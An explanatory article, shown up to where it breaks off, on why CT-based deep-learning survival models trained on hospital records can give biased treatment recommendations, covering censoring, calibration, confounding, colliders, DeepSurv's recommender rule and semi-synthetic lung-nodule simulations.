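# Deep-learning survival prediction from CT scans for treatment decisions: biased recommendations and the validation needed before clinical use

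## What a CT survival model predicts

A CT survival model estimates from a computed tomography (CT) scan how long a patient is likely to live. Most such models come from cancer care, where doctors routinely scan patients before deciding on treatment and hospitals have years of scans along with dates of death. The recent ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants a computer adjusts until the output fits the records. Some researchers propose using the estimates to tell patients what to expect, while others propose the harder task of using them to help choose a treatment.

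### From scan to risk score

A CT scanner measures how strongly each small block of the body, called a voxel, absorbs X-rays. It produces a three-dimensional grid with one number per voxel, on the Hounsfield scale, where air is about −1,000 and water is 0. The scale is the same for every patient, so a program can work on the numbers directly.

Wang, Sharpnack and Lee (2025) built a fairly typical pipeline for lung cancer in *Improving lung cancer diagnosis and survival prediction with deep learning*. They resampled each scan to 1 mm voxels, isolated the lungs with a density threshold, and ran an existing detector to find the five most suspicious nodules. They then cropped a cube 96 voxels wide around each nodule. The network reduces the roughly 4.4 million numbers in these five cubes to a single number.

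The network reduces each cube mostly through convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, often 3 × 3 × 3, across the cube. At each position it multiplies the weights by the voxel values underneath and adds the products, so the sum is large where the local pattern resembles the weights. The next layer does the same to the previous layer's output, which lets the network respond to larger shapes. In Wang and colleagues' design, the network turns each cube into a list of 128 numbers, the learned features, and its last few layers combine the five lists into a single risk score.

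Nobody specifies what the 128 features should stand for. Training keeps whatever improves the prediction. A network therefore uses every pattern in the image that goes along with the outcome, as van Amsterdam, Verhoeff and colleagues (2019), in *Eliminating biasing signals in lung cancer images for prognosis predictions*, point out, including patterns unknown to doctors. Their own network is small enough to describe whole. It takes a flat crop of 51 × 51 pixels around a nodule, passes it through five convolutional layers and a few denser ones, and arrives at six features. The final layer then works like linear regression:

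$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_t\, t + \sum_j \beta_j a_j$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted survival, the $a_j$ are the features, the $\beta_j$ are their weights, and $t$ is 0 or 1 depending on which of two treatments the patient had. A survival model can thus use treatment as an input alongside the image.

Other recent models follow much the same plan. *Value-Monotonicity Matters* (2026) uses a deliberately ordinary network because it compares training methods. The network processes scans with a compact 3D convolutional encoder, adds clinical data and outputs one score. For cancers of the upper throat, *Integrating computed tomography image features improves clinical prediction models* starts from a 192 mm box around the tumour, at 2 mm resolution. *A novel multimodal model integrating CT-based deep learning and clinical information* has a different output. It takes three slices, from the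 upper, middle and lower parts of a lung tumour, and predicts only whether the patient will be alive after one year.

### Censoring and hazard ratios

Predicting survival time differs from ordinary regression because many patients in the records have not died. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) lists three reasons a patient's survival time may be unknown: the study closes before the patient dies, the patient drops out of contact, or a different event makes further follow-up impossible. Researchers then know only that the patient survived at least until follow-up ended, and they call the patient *censored*. Of the 991 people with lung cancer in Wang and colleagues' data, 427 had died of it and the other 564 count as censored.

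*DeepSurv*, the paper that introduced an early neural network for survival prediction, notes that discarding patients who leave a study early or are still alive when it ends can bias a model. Long survivors are often still alive at the end, so a model built without them would underestimate survival. Keeping these patients in the data requires assuming that those who leave have the same outlook as those who stay, which is false when patients withdraw because they are getting worse.

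Four invented patients show how a network can use incomplete records.

| Patient | What the record holds | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| A | died at 5 months | 0.9 |
| B | moved away at 9 months, alive | 0.2 |
| C | died at 14 months | −0.5 |
| D | alive at 36 months, when the study closed | 0.1 |

Most networks of this kind build on the Cox model, a standard method in medical statistics since the 1970s. It concerns the *hazard*, the rate of death at a given moment among people still alive, and assumes that each patient's hazard is a common baseline multiplied by a personal factor:

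$$\lambda(t \mid x) = \lambda_0(t)\, e^{f(x)}$$

In this formula, $t$ is time, $x$ is the scan and $f(x)$ is the risk score. If patient A's score is 0.7 higher than patient B's, A's hazard is $e^{0.7} \approx 2$ times B's at every moment. The ratio of the two hazards is called the *hazard ratio*.

For each death, the computer adds up the hazards of everyone still under observation and calculates the share belonging to the patient who died. When A dies, all four patients are under observation and A's share is 46%. When C dies, B has already left, so only C and D remain and C's share is 35%. Training adjusts the weights to raise these shares. A censored patient such as B is included in the calculation for every death that occurs while they are being followed. Wang and colleagues observe that the method uses only the order of the deaths, not the time between them.

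Hazard ratios also compare whole groups. Clark and colleagues work through a trial in which 164 patients received radiotherapy with or without chemotherapy after lung cancer surgery. The hazard ratio for relapse was 0.58 in favour of adding chemotherapy, meaning that at any given moment, patients still free of relapse had a 42% lower rate of relapse with the combination. By the end, 69% of patients given the combination had relapsed, compared with 81% of those given radiotherapy alone, so the proportion who relapsed was not 42% lower.

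### Ranking and calibration

A risk score is relative, so researchers also need the baseline, which they estimate separately, to turn it into a probability. *Discrete-Time Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Mortality Prediction* (2026) does this to get each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. If a patient with a score of 0 has an 80% chance of surviving one year, Patient A's chance is 0.8 raised to the power $e^{0.9}$, which is 58%.

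The usual measure of success, the *C-index* (concordance index), ignores the baseline. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks in the right order. *Gene expression based survival prediction for cancer patients* defines a pair as comparable if we can tell who died first, which requires either that both deaths are on record or that one patient was still under observation when the other died. Among the four patients above, the comparable pairs are A–B, A–C, A–D and C–D. B and C are not comparable because B left at 9 months and may have died before or after C died at month 14. B and D are not comparable because neither death is on record. The model correctly ranks A as higher risk in all three of A's pairs, but it ranks D as higher risk than C, who died first. Three correct pairs out of four give a C-index of 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking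 would give 1.

If the baseline changes so that a patient with a score of 0 has a 60% chance of surviving the year, Patient A's predicted chance falls from 58% to 28%, but the C-index stays at 0.75. Every version of the index measures only how well a model orders patients, as da Silva and Alvares (2026) explain in *The C-index illusion*. A model can therefore rank patients almost perfectly and still give probabilities that are systematically wrong.

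A model is well *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often the event occurs, so that 10 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% go on to have it. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a poorly calibrated model that predicts a 70% chance of surviving the year for each of 100 patients, of whom 50 survive. They also reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that about 72% relied on measures that did not fit the stated aim, often the C-index when the aim was to predict a time or a probability.

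Poor calibration can change who gets treated, even when a score ranks patients well. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two British scores for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke that rank patients about equally well (0.771 and 0.776 on a measure closely related to the C-index). If treatment starts at a 20% risk, the well-calibrated score would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other, which overestimates risk, would select 206.

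Researchers should calculate both measures on patients whose data they did not use to build the model, which is called *held-out validation*. Otherwise, a flexible network can score well by fitting chance patterns in its training data.

### Three questions about one patient

A 70-year-old woman with a small lung tumour that has not spread could have surgery to remove part of the lung, or stereotactic radiotherapy, which aims a few high, precisely focused doses of radiation at the tumour. She might ask how long she will probably live, how long she would live with each treatment, or which treatment is better for her.

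How long she will probably live is her *prognosis*, the expected course of her illness under the care that similar patients have usually received. The usual care is part of the answer. van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, show how much it can matter with Dutch records of 2,045 people starting dialysis for kidney failure. For a patient of 50 on haemodialysis, they put the risk of dying within ten years at about 43% if kidney transplants went on as in the recent past. If nobody received a transplant, it would be 59–62%. A doctor could call either figure "the prognosis". The 43% belongs to a particular *treatment policy*, meaning the rule or habit by which patients come to get one treatment or another. (The average outcome to expect if doctors treated everyone as a policy prescribes is its *policy value*.)

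A *prediction under intervention* estimates the outcome if doctors gave a particular treatment, whatever they would otherwise have chosen. She needs one prediction of how long she would live with surgery and another of how long she would live with radiotherapy. The difference between them is the *treatment effect*, which bears directly on which option is better for her, though she may also care about side effects and the risk of the operation.

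No record contains the difference between one patient's survival with surgery and her survival with radiotherapy. If she has the operation, nobody can observe how she would have fared with radiotherapy. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* (Sanchez, Voisey and colleagues, 2022) explains that the records a model learns from are therefore always missing one of the two outcomes. Researchers can check predicted survival under the treatment given against a date of death, but they have to estimate a treatment effect by comparing groups of people.

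### Comparing groups of patients

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments at random. The groups are therefore similar on average in age, fitness and even things nobody measured, so a difference in survival larger than chance would explain comes from the treatment. *Observational data* are records of cases in which doctors and patients chose the treatment. Most CT survival models are trained on data of this kind from hospital archives.

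For the woman with the lung tumour, randomised trials favour radiotherapy and hospital records favour surgery. *Definitive radiotherapy for non-small-cell lung cancer* reviews the trials, which closed early because too few patients joined. Two of them had 58 patients in total, and three-year survival was 95% with radiotherapy and 79% with surgery. The hazard ratio was 0.14 in favour of radiotherapy, but the confidence interval ran from 0.017 to 1.19, which covers everything from a near-total reduction in risk to a slight increase. *Surgery Versus Stereotactic Radiotherapy in Patients over 75 Years* uses hospital records to compare 127 surgical patients with 85 who had radiotherapy. Five-year survival was 47.3% with surgery and 31.5% with radiotherapy, a difference that might still be due to chance (p = 0.068).

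The trial patients were younger and came from a different population, so the figures do not flatly contradict each other. But surgeons operate on people fit enough for an operation, who tend to live longer anyway. This weakens the hospital comparison, and adding more patients would not fix it. The study matched patients on recorded characteristics, but matching cannot account for differences that were not recorded. *Surgery or radiotherapy for early-stage cancer study (SORT) target trial protocol* likewise criticises earlier non-randomised comparisons of these treatments for not fully dealing with "confounding by indication", where the reasons for choosing a treatment also affect the outcome.

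Fitness is a *confounder* here, a factor that affects both which treatment a patient gets and how the patient fares. A *causal diagram* (or directed acyclic graph) shows such beliefs as arrows from causes to effects. The diagram for this example has three arrows: fitness → treatment, fitness → survival, and treatment → survival. Researchers use it to decide which factors an analysis must adjust for, in this case fitness, and which it must not. *Causal evidence in health decision making* stresses that a missing arrow is also a claim, namely that one thing has no direct effect on another. The data alone cannot prove the diagram correct, so Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, see its main value in making assumptions open to dispute.

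Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate of a treatment's effect less accurate if one of them is a *mediator*, a step between treatment and outcome. For example, blood-pressure tablets prevent strokes largely by lowering blood pressure, so comparing only patients with equal pressure after treatment would make the tablets look nearly useless. A scan taken before treatment cannot show a mediator of that treatment, but one taken halfway through chemotherapy can, because the tumour may already have shrunk.

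A *collider* is a factor with two or more causes, and the problem it creates is less intuitive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a general hospital that treats all the lung cancer in its region. One of its doctors is also the national specialist in carcinoid tumours, which make up about 1% of lung cancers, and every carcinoid patient in the country travels to see that doctor. Of every 1,000 lung cancer patients at the hospital, about 900 are local, and about 9 of those have a carcinoid. Nearly all of the 100 from elsewhere have one. Living far away therefore looks like a strong risk factor for carcinoid tumours among the hospital's patients, even though it makes no difference in the country as a whole.

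Treatment at this hospital is the collider because living nearby and having a carcinoid both lead to it. Studying only the hospital's patients holds treatment there fixed, which creates a link between these two otherwise unrelated things. Adding "treated at this hospital" as a variable in a larger study creates the same link.

A CT survival model trained on hospital records estimates how long patients with a given scan live under the treatments their doctors chose. Choosing a treatment requires an estimate of how long the same patient would live under each available treatment.

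## Theory: how an accurate prognosis can give wrong treatment advice

A hypothetical hospital has treated 1,000 people with early lung cancer, half of them fit and half frail. Its doctors chose surgery for 80% of the fit patients and 20% of the frail ones, and radiotherapy for the rest. Radiotherapy is better for both groups by 5 percentage points.

| | Had surgery | Alive at five years | Had radiotherapy | Alive at five years |
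|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 400 | 320 (80%) | 100 | 85 (85%) |
| Frail | 100 | 40 (40%) | 400 | 180 (45%) |
| All | 500 | 360 (72%) | 500 | 265 (53%) |

A model trained on these records without any measure of fitness can at best predict 72% survival after surgery and 53% after radiotherapy. Both figures are correct for the patients who had each treatment. If the same doctors treat next year's patients the same way, about 72% and 53% will survive again, and the model will look well calibrated on held-out data. But anyone who chooses a treatment by comparing these figures will pick surgery, even though it is worse for every patient.

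The error comes from the mix of patients. Fit patients make up 80% of the surgical group and 20% of the radiotherapy group, a gap of 60 points, and under either treatment their survival is 40 points higher than that of frail patients. That alone puts surgery 24 points ahead:

$$\underbrace{72 - 53}_{\text{model: } +19} \;=\; \underbrace{-5}_{\text{treatment effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{0.6 \times 40}_{\text{confounding: } +24}$$

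If the doctors had followed the model and operated on all 1,000 patients, 600 would have survived five years. With the treatments the doctors actually chose, 625 survived, and with radiotherapy for all, 650 would have. The policy values, here five-year survival rates, are therefore 60% for the model's advice, 62.5% for past practice and 65% for the best policy.

Records from a million patients would give the same 72% and 53% with less random error. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) stress in *From algorithms to action* that neither larger datasets nor more flexible algorithms solve this problem. Recording patients' fitness would solve it here, because the model could then compare 80% with 85% and 40% with 45%.

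Some predictors of survival can be left out without biasing the comparison between treatments. The same paper has a causal diagram for the choice between surgery and radiotherapy. In it, older patients get surgery less often and also die sooner, so an analysis has to adjust for age. A genetic variant in the diagram also affects survival, but the doctors never saw the test result, so it could not influence their choice of treatment. Leaving the variant out makes predictions less precise but does not bias the comparison.

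### Leaving treatment out of the model

Researchers who build a survival model must decide how to handle the treatments recorded in their data. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) examines three common choices: ignoring treatment, including it as a predictor, and keeping only patients who did (or did not) receive it.

A model that ignores treatment predicts survival under past care. If the model for the invented hospital had fitness as an input but not treatment, it would predict 81% survival for fit patients and 44% for frail ones. Those figures could help a patient plan, but they are averages over both treatments, so they don't show which one is better.

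The best-known example is a mid-1990s project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, recounts that one of the methods produced readable rules, including one that linked a history of asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that acted on the prediction would have sent these patients home, without the care that made their risk low.

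High predicted risk can mislead too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. It correctly predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and a doctor might therefore spare them radiotherapy as futile. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped most. (They would then die early, as predicted, which is why accuracy figures can hide this harm once a model is in use.)

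The problem is subtler when treatment starts after the prediction. QRISK3, a British score, estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* cites the national guideline that doctors should consider statins, which lower cholesterol, for anyone whose risk is above 10%. The developers of QRISK3 used people who were not on statins at the start but ignored any statins they took later, as van Geloven and colleagues explained in their 2020 paper on the role of treatment in prediction models. Suppose a group's risk would be 12% without statins and 9% with them, and 70% of the group start taking them soon after the first visit. The recorded risk will be 9.9%, just under the threshold. A doctor who reads this as the risk without treatment will withhold statins from people who qualify for them.

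### Treatment as an input

Including treatment as a predictor does not by itself fix this, even though it lets a doctor compare the predicted risks with and without treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues give an example using PREDICT, a model built on data from more than 400,000 people in primary care in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes blood pressure drugs, the model predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. If the treatment input is changed to "no" and everything else stays the same, her predicted risk falls to 8%.

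This does not mean that she would be safer without the tablets. The likely explanation is that people on these drugs have had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk even if their pressure is normal now, and the model does not include that history. This is the fit-and-frail problem in the opposite direction, because the treated patients here are sicker than they look rather than healthier.

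The two risks have a causal meaning if the other predictors form a *valid adjustment set*. These predictors must account for all the confounding, and none of them may be a consequence of the treatment. The selection of patients into the data must not have created a false association either. Van Geloven and colleagues illustrate this last condition with phone apps that collected covid-19 data. If inactive people and people with symptoms were both more likely to use an app, its data would link exercise with infection even if exercise made no difference.

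Including a predictor that is a consequence of treatment can cause two errors at once. OpenSAFELY, a study of more than 17 million British adults, produced a model in which current smokers had a lower hazard of dying from covid-19 than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes. Comparing smokers and non-smokers with equally damaged lungs removes much of the harm that smoking does, because lung damage is a mediator. Lung damage is also a collider, because it has causes other than smoking. A non-smoker with bad lungs probably has one of these other causes, perhaps a genetic one, which may itself raise the risk of dying from covid-19 and so make the non-smokers in the comparison look even worse. The study's paper warned against a causal reading, but policymakers in France nearly left smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people.

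A model's predictors can include consequences of treatment even if they all date from the same day. Most people who smoke today have smoked for years, and most patients already on a drug have likewise taken it for years, so it may already have affected the other predictors. Researchers avoid this problem if they include only patients who have yet to start either treatment, which is possible for a first choice between surgery and radiotherapy.

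### Training only on treated patients

The remaining option is to train the model only on patients who had the treatment. In the invented hospital, a model trained on surgical patients would predict 72% survival after surgery, but only 60% would survive if the doctors operated on everyone. A second model trained on the radiotherapy patients would predict 53% survival. Subtracting this from 72% gives the same false 19-point advantage as before, because splitting the data by treatment makes the same comparison as entering treatment as a predictor.

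This design is common in research on ECMO, in which a heart-lung machine adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose heart or lungs are failing. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that built models to predict outcomes on the machine. All 58 used only patients who had been on it, yet in 11 the main stated aim was to help doctors decide whether to connect a new patient. If such a model predicts a 30% chance of survival, that is a strong reason to use the machine for a patient whose chance without it is 5%, but no reason to use it for one whose chance is 30% anyway. Doctors can't tell from the model which case applies, because its data include no patients treated without ECMO.

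EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, has the same gap. Some have suggested using it to decide whether to operate, but everyone in its data had surgery.

Keeping only untreated patients introduces another bias if researchers also drop those who started treatment later. A patient has to live until month six to start treatment then. Patients who die in month two therefore stay in the untreated group, while many of the longer survivors are removed from it, so survival without treatment looks shorter than it is. Epidemiologists call this *immortal time bias*.

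### DeepSurv's recommender rule

Neural networks inherit these problems. *DeepSurv*, the early survival network, came with a rule for recommending treatments that shows where the assumptions enter. Treatment is one of the network's inputs. For each patient, the computer runs the network twice, once with the treatment set to $i$ and once with it set to $j$, and subtracts one log hazard from the other:

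$$\text{rec}_{ij}(x) = \log\frac{\lambda_0(t)\,e^{h_i(x)}}{\lambda_0(t)\,e^{h_j(x)}} = h_i(x) - h_j(x)$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the risk score of a patient with data $x$ under treatment $i$, and the baseline hazard $\lambda_0(t)$ cancels out. A positive result means a higher predicted hazard with treatment $i$, so the rule recommends $j$. An ordinary Cox model without interaction terms between treatment and patient features gives every patient the same difference, and therefore the same recommendation. Networks are useful because they can learn which features change the difference without having them specified in advance.

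Let $i$ be surgery and $j$ radiotherapy at the invented hospital. If the hazard ratio between the treatments stays constant over the five years, we can calculate it from the survival figures alone.

| Data behind the prediction | Survival with surgery and radiotherapy | Hazard ratio | $\text{rec}_{ij}$ | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness unknown | 72% and 53% | 0.52 | −0.66 | surgery |
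| Fit patient | 80% and 85% | 1.37 | +0.32 | radiotherapy |
| Frail patient | 40% and 45% | 1.15 | +0.14 | radiotherapy |

The formula is the same in each row, but it gives a treatment effect only when $x$ contains the right variables. Van Geloven and colleagues' earlier paper lists three assumptions needed to analyze hospital records. *Exchangeability* requires that patients with the same $x$ who got different treatments would have fared the same on average if they had been treated alike. This fails if $x$ leaves out fitness. *Positivity* requires that every kind of patient sometimes gets each treatment. If no frail patient had ever had surgery, the network would still predict how frail patients would fare after surgery, but only by extrapolating from fit ones. *Consistency* requires, roughly, that the treatment in the records is the one now on offer. The label "surgery" is too broad if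 it covers removing either a small wedge of lung or a whole lung.

Even if all three hold, the network has to fit the data well. The rule also assumes that both treatments share one baseline hazard, so the ratio of their hazards is the same in the first week as in the fifth year. That is doubtful for surgery, because some patients die soon after the operation and any benefit comes later, and a constant ratio cannot represent a risk that is higher at first and lower afterwards.

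*DeepSurv* first tested the rule on simulated patients whose treatment was assigned at random, so exchangeability held by design. Without confounding, the network could learn how a treatment's effect varies between patients. *DeepSurv* then trained the network on records of 1,546 breast cancer patients from Rotterdam and used it to recommend treatments for 686 patients in a German trial. Median survival was 40.1 months among patients whose actual treatment matched the recommendation and 31.8 months among the rest.

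This is better evidence than a comparison within hospital records, but it does not show that tailoring the advice to each patient helped. If a rule recommended hormone treatment to everyone, the comparison would be between patients who had the treatment and patients who did not, so any average benefit of the treatment would count as a success for the rule. *DeepSurv* makes the same point about the ordinary Cox model. To establish that tailoring helped, a study would have to show that the network's recommendations lead to better outcomes than giving everyone the treatment that works better on average.

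### What scans add

The paper ended by suggesting that networks could extend the approach to medical images. Controlling what goes into $x$ is much harder with images.

Choosing variables for accurate prediction differs from choosing them to answer a causal question, even when every variable has a name. *Reflection on modern methods* (Arnold, Davies and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with blood clots in cancer patients. A published model started with 20 candidate predictors, and an automatic procedure cut them to two: the site of the tumour and the level of D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood once clotting has begun. D-dimer is an excellent predictor because it is a sign of a clot, but it does not cause one. A researcher estimating how much chemotherapy raises the risk of clots would need a different list, which, according to the paper's diagram, consists of age, sex,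 tumour site and tumour size. Platelet count is excluded, however well it predicts clots, because chemotherapy has part of its effect through it. No algorithm can work out this list from predictive accuracy, because the list depends on what causes what.

A network trained on scans learns its own unnamed features, so there is no list of candidate variables to choose from. Some of these features will reflect confounders, which can help. For example, muscle wasting on a CT scan is a sign of frailty, so a network that detects it partly adjusts for fitness even if nobody recorded the patient's fitness.

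Partial adjustment may not be enough. Suppose that in the invented hospital 80% of frail patients have visibly wasted muscle, and so do 20% of fit ones, and that doctors judge fitness from how the patient walks and breathes, not from the muscle on the scan. A network that detects the wasting perfectly would make these predictions:

| Muscle on the scan | Predicted survival with surgery | Predicted survival with radiotherapy | Apparent advantage of surgery |
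|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 78% | 65% | 13 points |
| Wasted | 60% | 47% | 13 points |

The false advantage has shrunk from 19 points to 13, but the advice is still wrong for everyone. The muscle would have to indicate fitness correctly in about 96% of patients before the two treatments looked equally good. Yet the network's predictions have improved, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would see progress.

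Other patterns can make the comparison worse. Chest scans show emphysema, lung damage that smoking often causes, so a network given both scans and smoking history can repeat the OpenSAFELY error without anyone choosing to include lung disease. Scans also show traces of earlier treatment. A metal stent in a coronary artery marks a patient whose heart disease has already been treated. If such patients live longer than others with similar heart disease, the network may treat the stent as a good sign, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. A scan may even show a collider that was present before treatment, as in a simulation with real lung nodules that the next section describes.

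Researchers can repair a model with named inputs once they notice the problem. In the pneumonia project, they could set the weight on asthma to zero or make it positive. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to 14,199 of the patients and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspected that earlier or more aggressive care was again the reason. The original team had neural networks that were more accurate than logistic regression, but did not use them on patients. The team knew how to correct for asthma, but held back because the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see, for example that pregnancy lowers risk. This difficulty is greater with a CT network that has 128 unnamed features, because it has no input called "asthma" to correct.

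### When baseline risk does guide treatment

Prognosis can help doctors choose treatments. Trials often report a relative effect, such as a 20% reduction in the risk of death. If that reduction is the same for everyone, treatment lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points for a patient whose risk is 50% (from 50% to 40%), but by only 2 points for one whose risk is 10% (from 10% to 8%). A model can therefore identify the patients who would benefit most, provided it predicts their risk without the treatment. It doesn't need to learn the treatment's causal effect, because the trial has already estimated it.

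This is why guidelines reserve statins for people above a certain risk. For the same reason, a trial's average result is a poor guide for many of its patients. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* (Kent, Rothwell and colleagues, 2010) shows this with invented trials. In the calculation below, a treatment prevents a quarter of bad outcomes over five years but causes 2 serious harms per 1,000 patients each year, or 1 per 100 over the five years.

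| Risk without treatment | Bad outcomes prevented per 100 patients | Harms caused per 100 patients | Net benefit per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| 30% | 7.5 | 1 | +6.5 |

Suppose a treatment reduces each patient's risk by a quarter but carries a 1% risk of harm. The break-even risk is the risk of harm divided by the relative reduction, or 1% ÷ 0.25 = 4%, and patients below it are harmed more than helped. If three-quarters of the patients in a trial have a 2% risk and the rest 30%, the trial will show a clear overall benefit even though the treatment does most of them more harm than good. *Multivariable risk prediction can greatly enhance the statistical power of clinical trial* describes a treatment that halves risk but causes 3 serious complications per 1,000 patients a year, or 1.5% over five years. It does net harm to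 anyone whose five-year risk is below 3%.

The relative effect of treatment does not always appear to be constant across risk levels. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 analyses that divided trial patients by predicted risk. In 13 of them, the absolute benefit varied with risk but the relative effect did not, as the argument requires. In another 10, the relative effect also appeared to vary. Five of these found a larger relative benefit at high risk, three found a benefit only at intermediate risk, and two found one only at the lowest risk. The remaining eight did not claim any variation.

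These counts support using the argument as a starting point, but not assuming that it holds without checking. Half of the analyses had fewer than about 1,900 patients, too few to rule out moderate differences in relative effect, so some of the 13 may have missed real variation. Some of the 10 may have found variation that was due to chance.

The argument fails when whatever raises the risk also changes how well the treatment works. For example, fast-growing tumours shorten life but also respond better to radiotherapy. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, involving the heart-lung machine. The machine may be futile for a patient at high risk of death, such as someone with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant. Other patients, such as some who have had a stem-cell transplant, may be at equally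 high risk, but the machine may still save them.

The benefit of treatment also depends on what the patient is likely to die of. Most CT survival models predict death from any cause, while a cancer treatment mainly prevents deaths from cancer. For example, two patients might each have a 50% chance of dying within five years, but one patient's risk comes entirely from the tumour, while the other's is 10 percentage points from the tumour and 40 from heart disease. A treatment that cuts cancer deaths by 20% lowers the five-year risk of death by about 10 percentage points for the first patient and 2 for the second, although their predicted survival is identical.

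Operations also carry a risk of their own, which need not rise or fall with the risk from the disease, and a single survival score mixes the two. Kent and colleagues cite surgery to clear a narrowed artery in the neck, which prevents strokes on average in patients with severe narrowing. Only patients with a high risk of stroke and no risk factors for surgical complications turned out to benefit.

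The argument helps even less when the choice is between two active treatments. If radiotherapy cuts the hazard of death by the same proportion in everyone, it is better for everyone's survival than the alternative, and baseline risk affects only the size of the benefit. A patient with little to gain might reasonably choose the other treatment because of side effects, but the model's prediction does not show which treatment is better for survival. That evidence has to come from trials, and the trials comparing surgery with radiotherapy in early lung cancer were too small to settle the question.

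The fit-and-frail example does not follow the constant-effect pattern either. Radiotherapy lowers the risk of death from 40% to 35% on average, a relative reduction of 12.5%. Applying this reduction to everyone would predict a gain of 2.5 percentage points for fit patients and 7.5 for frail ones, but the true gain is 5 points for both. The choice of treatment would still be right, because radiotherapy lowers the risk in both groups, but the estimated size of the benefit would be wrong. This matters to a patient weighing the benefit against side effects.

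### Whether critics overstate the danger

Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, respond to an article that called non-causal prediction models potentially futile and even harmful, a conclusion they describe as "overstated and misleading". They argue that prediction models were never meant to show what would happen if someone changed a risk factor, and that such models have other uses, such as informing patients and selecting participants for trials. A model can also help with treatment by identifying people at high risk, so that doctors can offer them an intervention that trials have shown to work on average.

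Their example is OxMIV, a tool that estimates the risk that someone with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence within a year. A high score might lead a clinic to offer more frequent appointments, treatment for drug use or help with housing. The score reflects current care, but this matters little because the clinic wants to identify people who do badly despite that care and might need more.

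Krishnadas, Leighton and Jones (2026), who wrote the original article, replied in *Precision psychiatry* that this is "actuarial triage" and not personalised treatment. They describe two patients who each have an 80% risk of metabolic problems from antipsychotic drugs. One might improve if doctors treated his cholesterol, while the other might need better control of blood sugar, but the score does not distinguish them. Doctors would give both patients general advice about diet and exercise, which they would also give at a risk of 20%. Krishnadas and colleagues nonetheless accept that non-causal models can be useful for triage if nobody presents them as a way of choosing treatments.

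The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Seyedsalehi and colleagues concede that choosing between treatment A, treatment B and no treatment requires causal methods. The two sides still disagree about how safe it is to act on a risk score in the simpler case, where doctors only decide who gets more care.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) formally analyzes what happens when a hospital that used to treat everyone, or no one, starts treating only patients whose predicted risk falls on one side of a threshold. Because the old policy was uniform, the model changes treatment for just one group. Adding treatment harms that group only if the treatment is bad for them, and taking it away harms them whenever it was helping. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy.

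The objection therefore holds when clinicians use a score to add a low-risk intervention that trials support, which is most of what a clinic would do with OxMIV. It is much weaker when they do less because a score is low or indicates a hopeless outlook. Doctors do use scores this way in cancer care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile.

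Triage often means giving some patients more care and others less. A clinic with a fixed number of appointments can give more to high-risk patients only by giving fewer to everyone else. If some of those other patients look low-risk because of the care they have been getting, they will lose the care that kept them well. The pneumonia model was meant for triage, not for choosing between drugs or operations, and it would still have sent people with asthma home.

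## Simulation studies with real scans and generated outcomes

Hospital records contain each patient's outcome under only one treatment, so nobody can check an estimated treatment effect against the true one. In a simulation, the researcher writes the equations that determine each patient's treatment and survival time, and can therefore calculate every patient's outcome under both treatments. If a treatment adds 1 unit of survival in these equations and a model estimates 0.66, the model has underestimated the effect by 0.34 units.

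The most useful simulations for CT models are *semi-synthetic*, meaning that they combine real patients' scans with computer-generated treatments and outcomes. The network has to find its features in real anatomy, but the researcher still knows the true treatment effect. These studies can't show that the equations used to generate the data match how treatments and outcomes arise in any hospital. They can reveal a real weakness in a method, but success shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

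### The 2019 lung-nodule simulation

The small six-feature network described earlier comes from a semi-synthetic study that van Amsterdam and colleagues published in 2019. They used 1,018 chest CT scans of 1,010 people from a public collection gathered at seven hospitals. The scans contain 2,609 lung nodules, which up to four radiologists had outlined slice by slice. From each outline they measured the nodule's size (the number of pixels inside) and its heterogeneity (how much those pixels vary in density). They dropped very small nodules and slices on which the radiologists disagreed, which left 5,015 slices for training and 1,528 slices from different nodules for validation.

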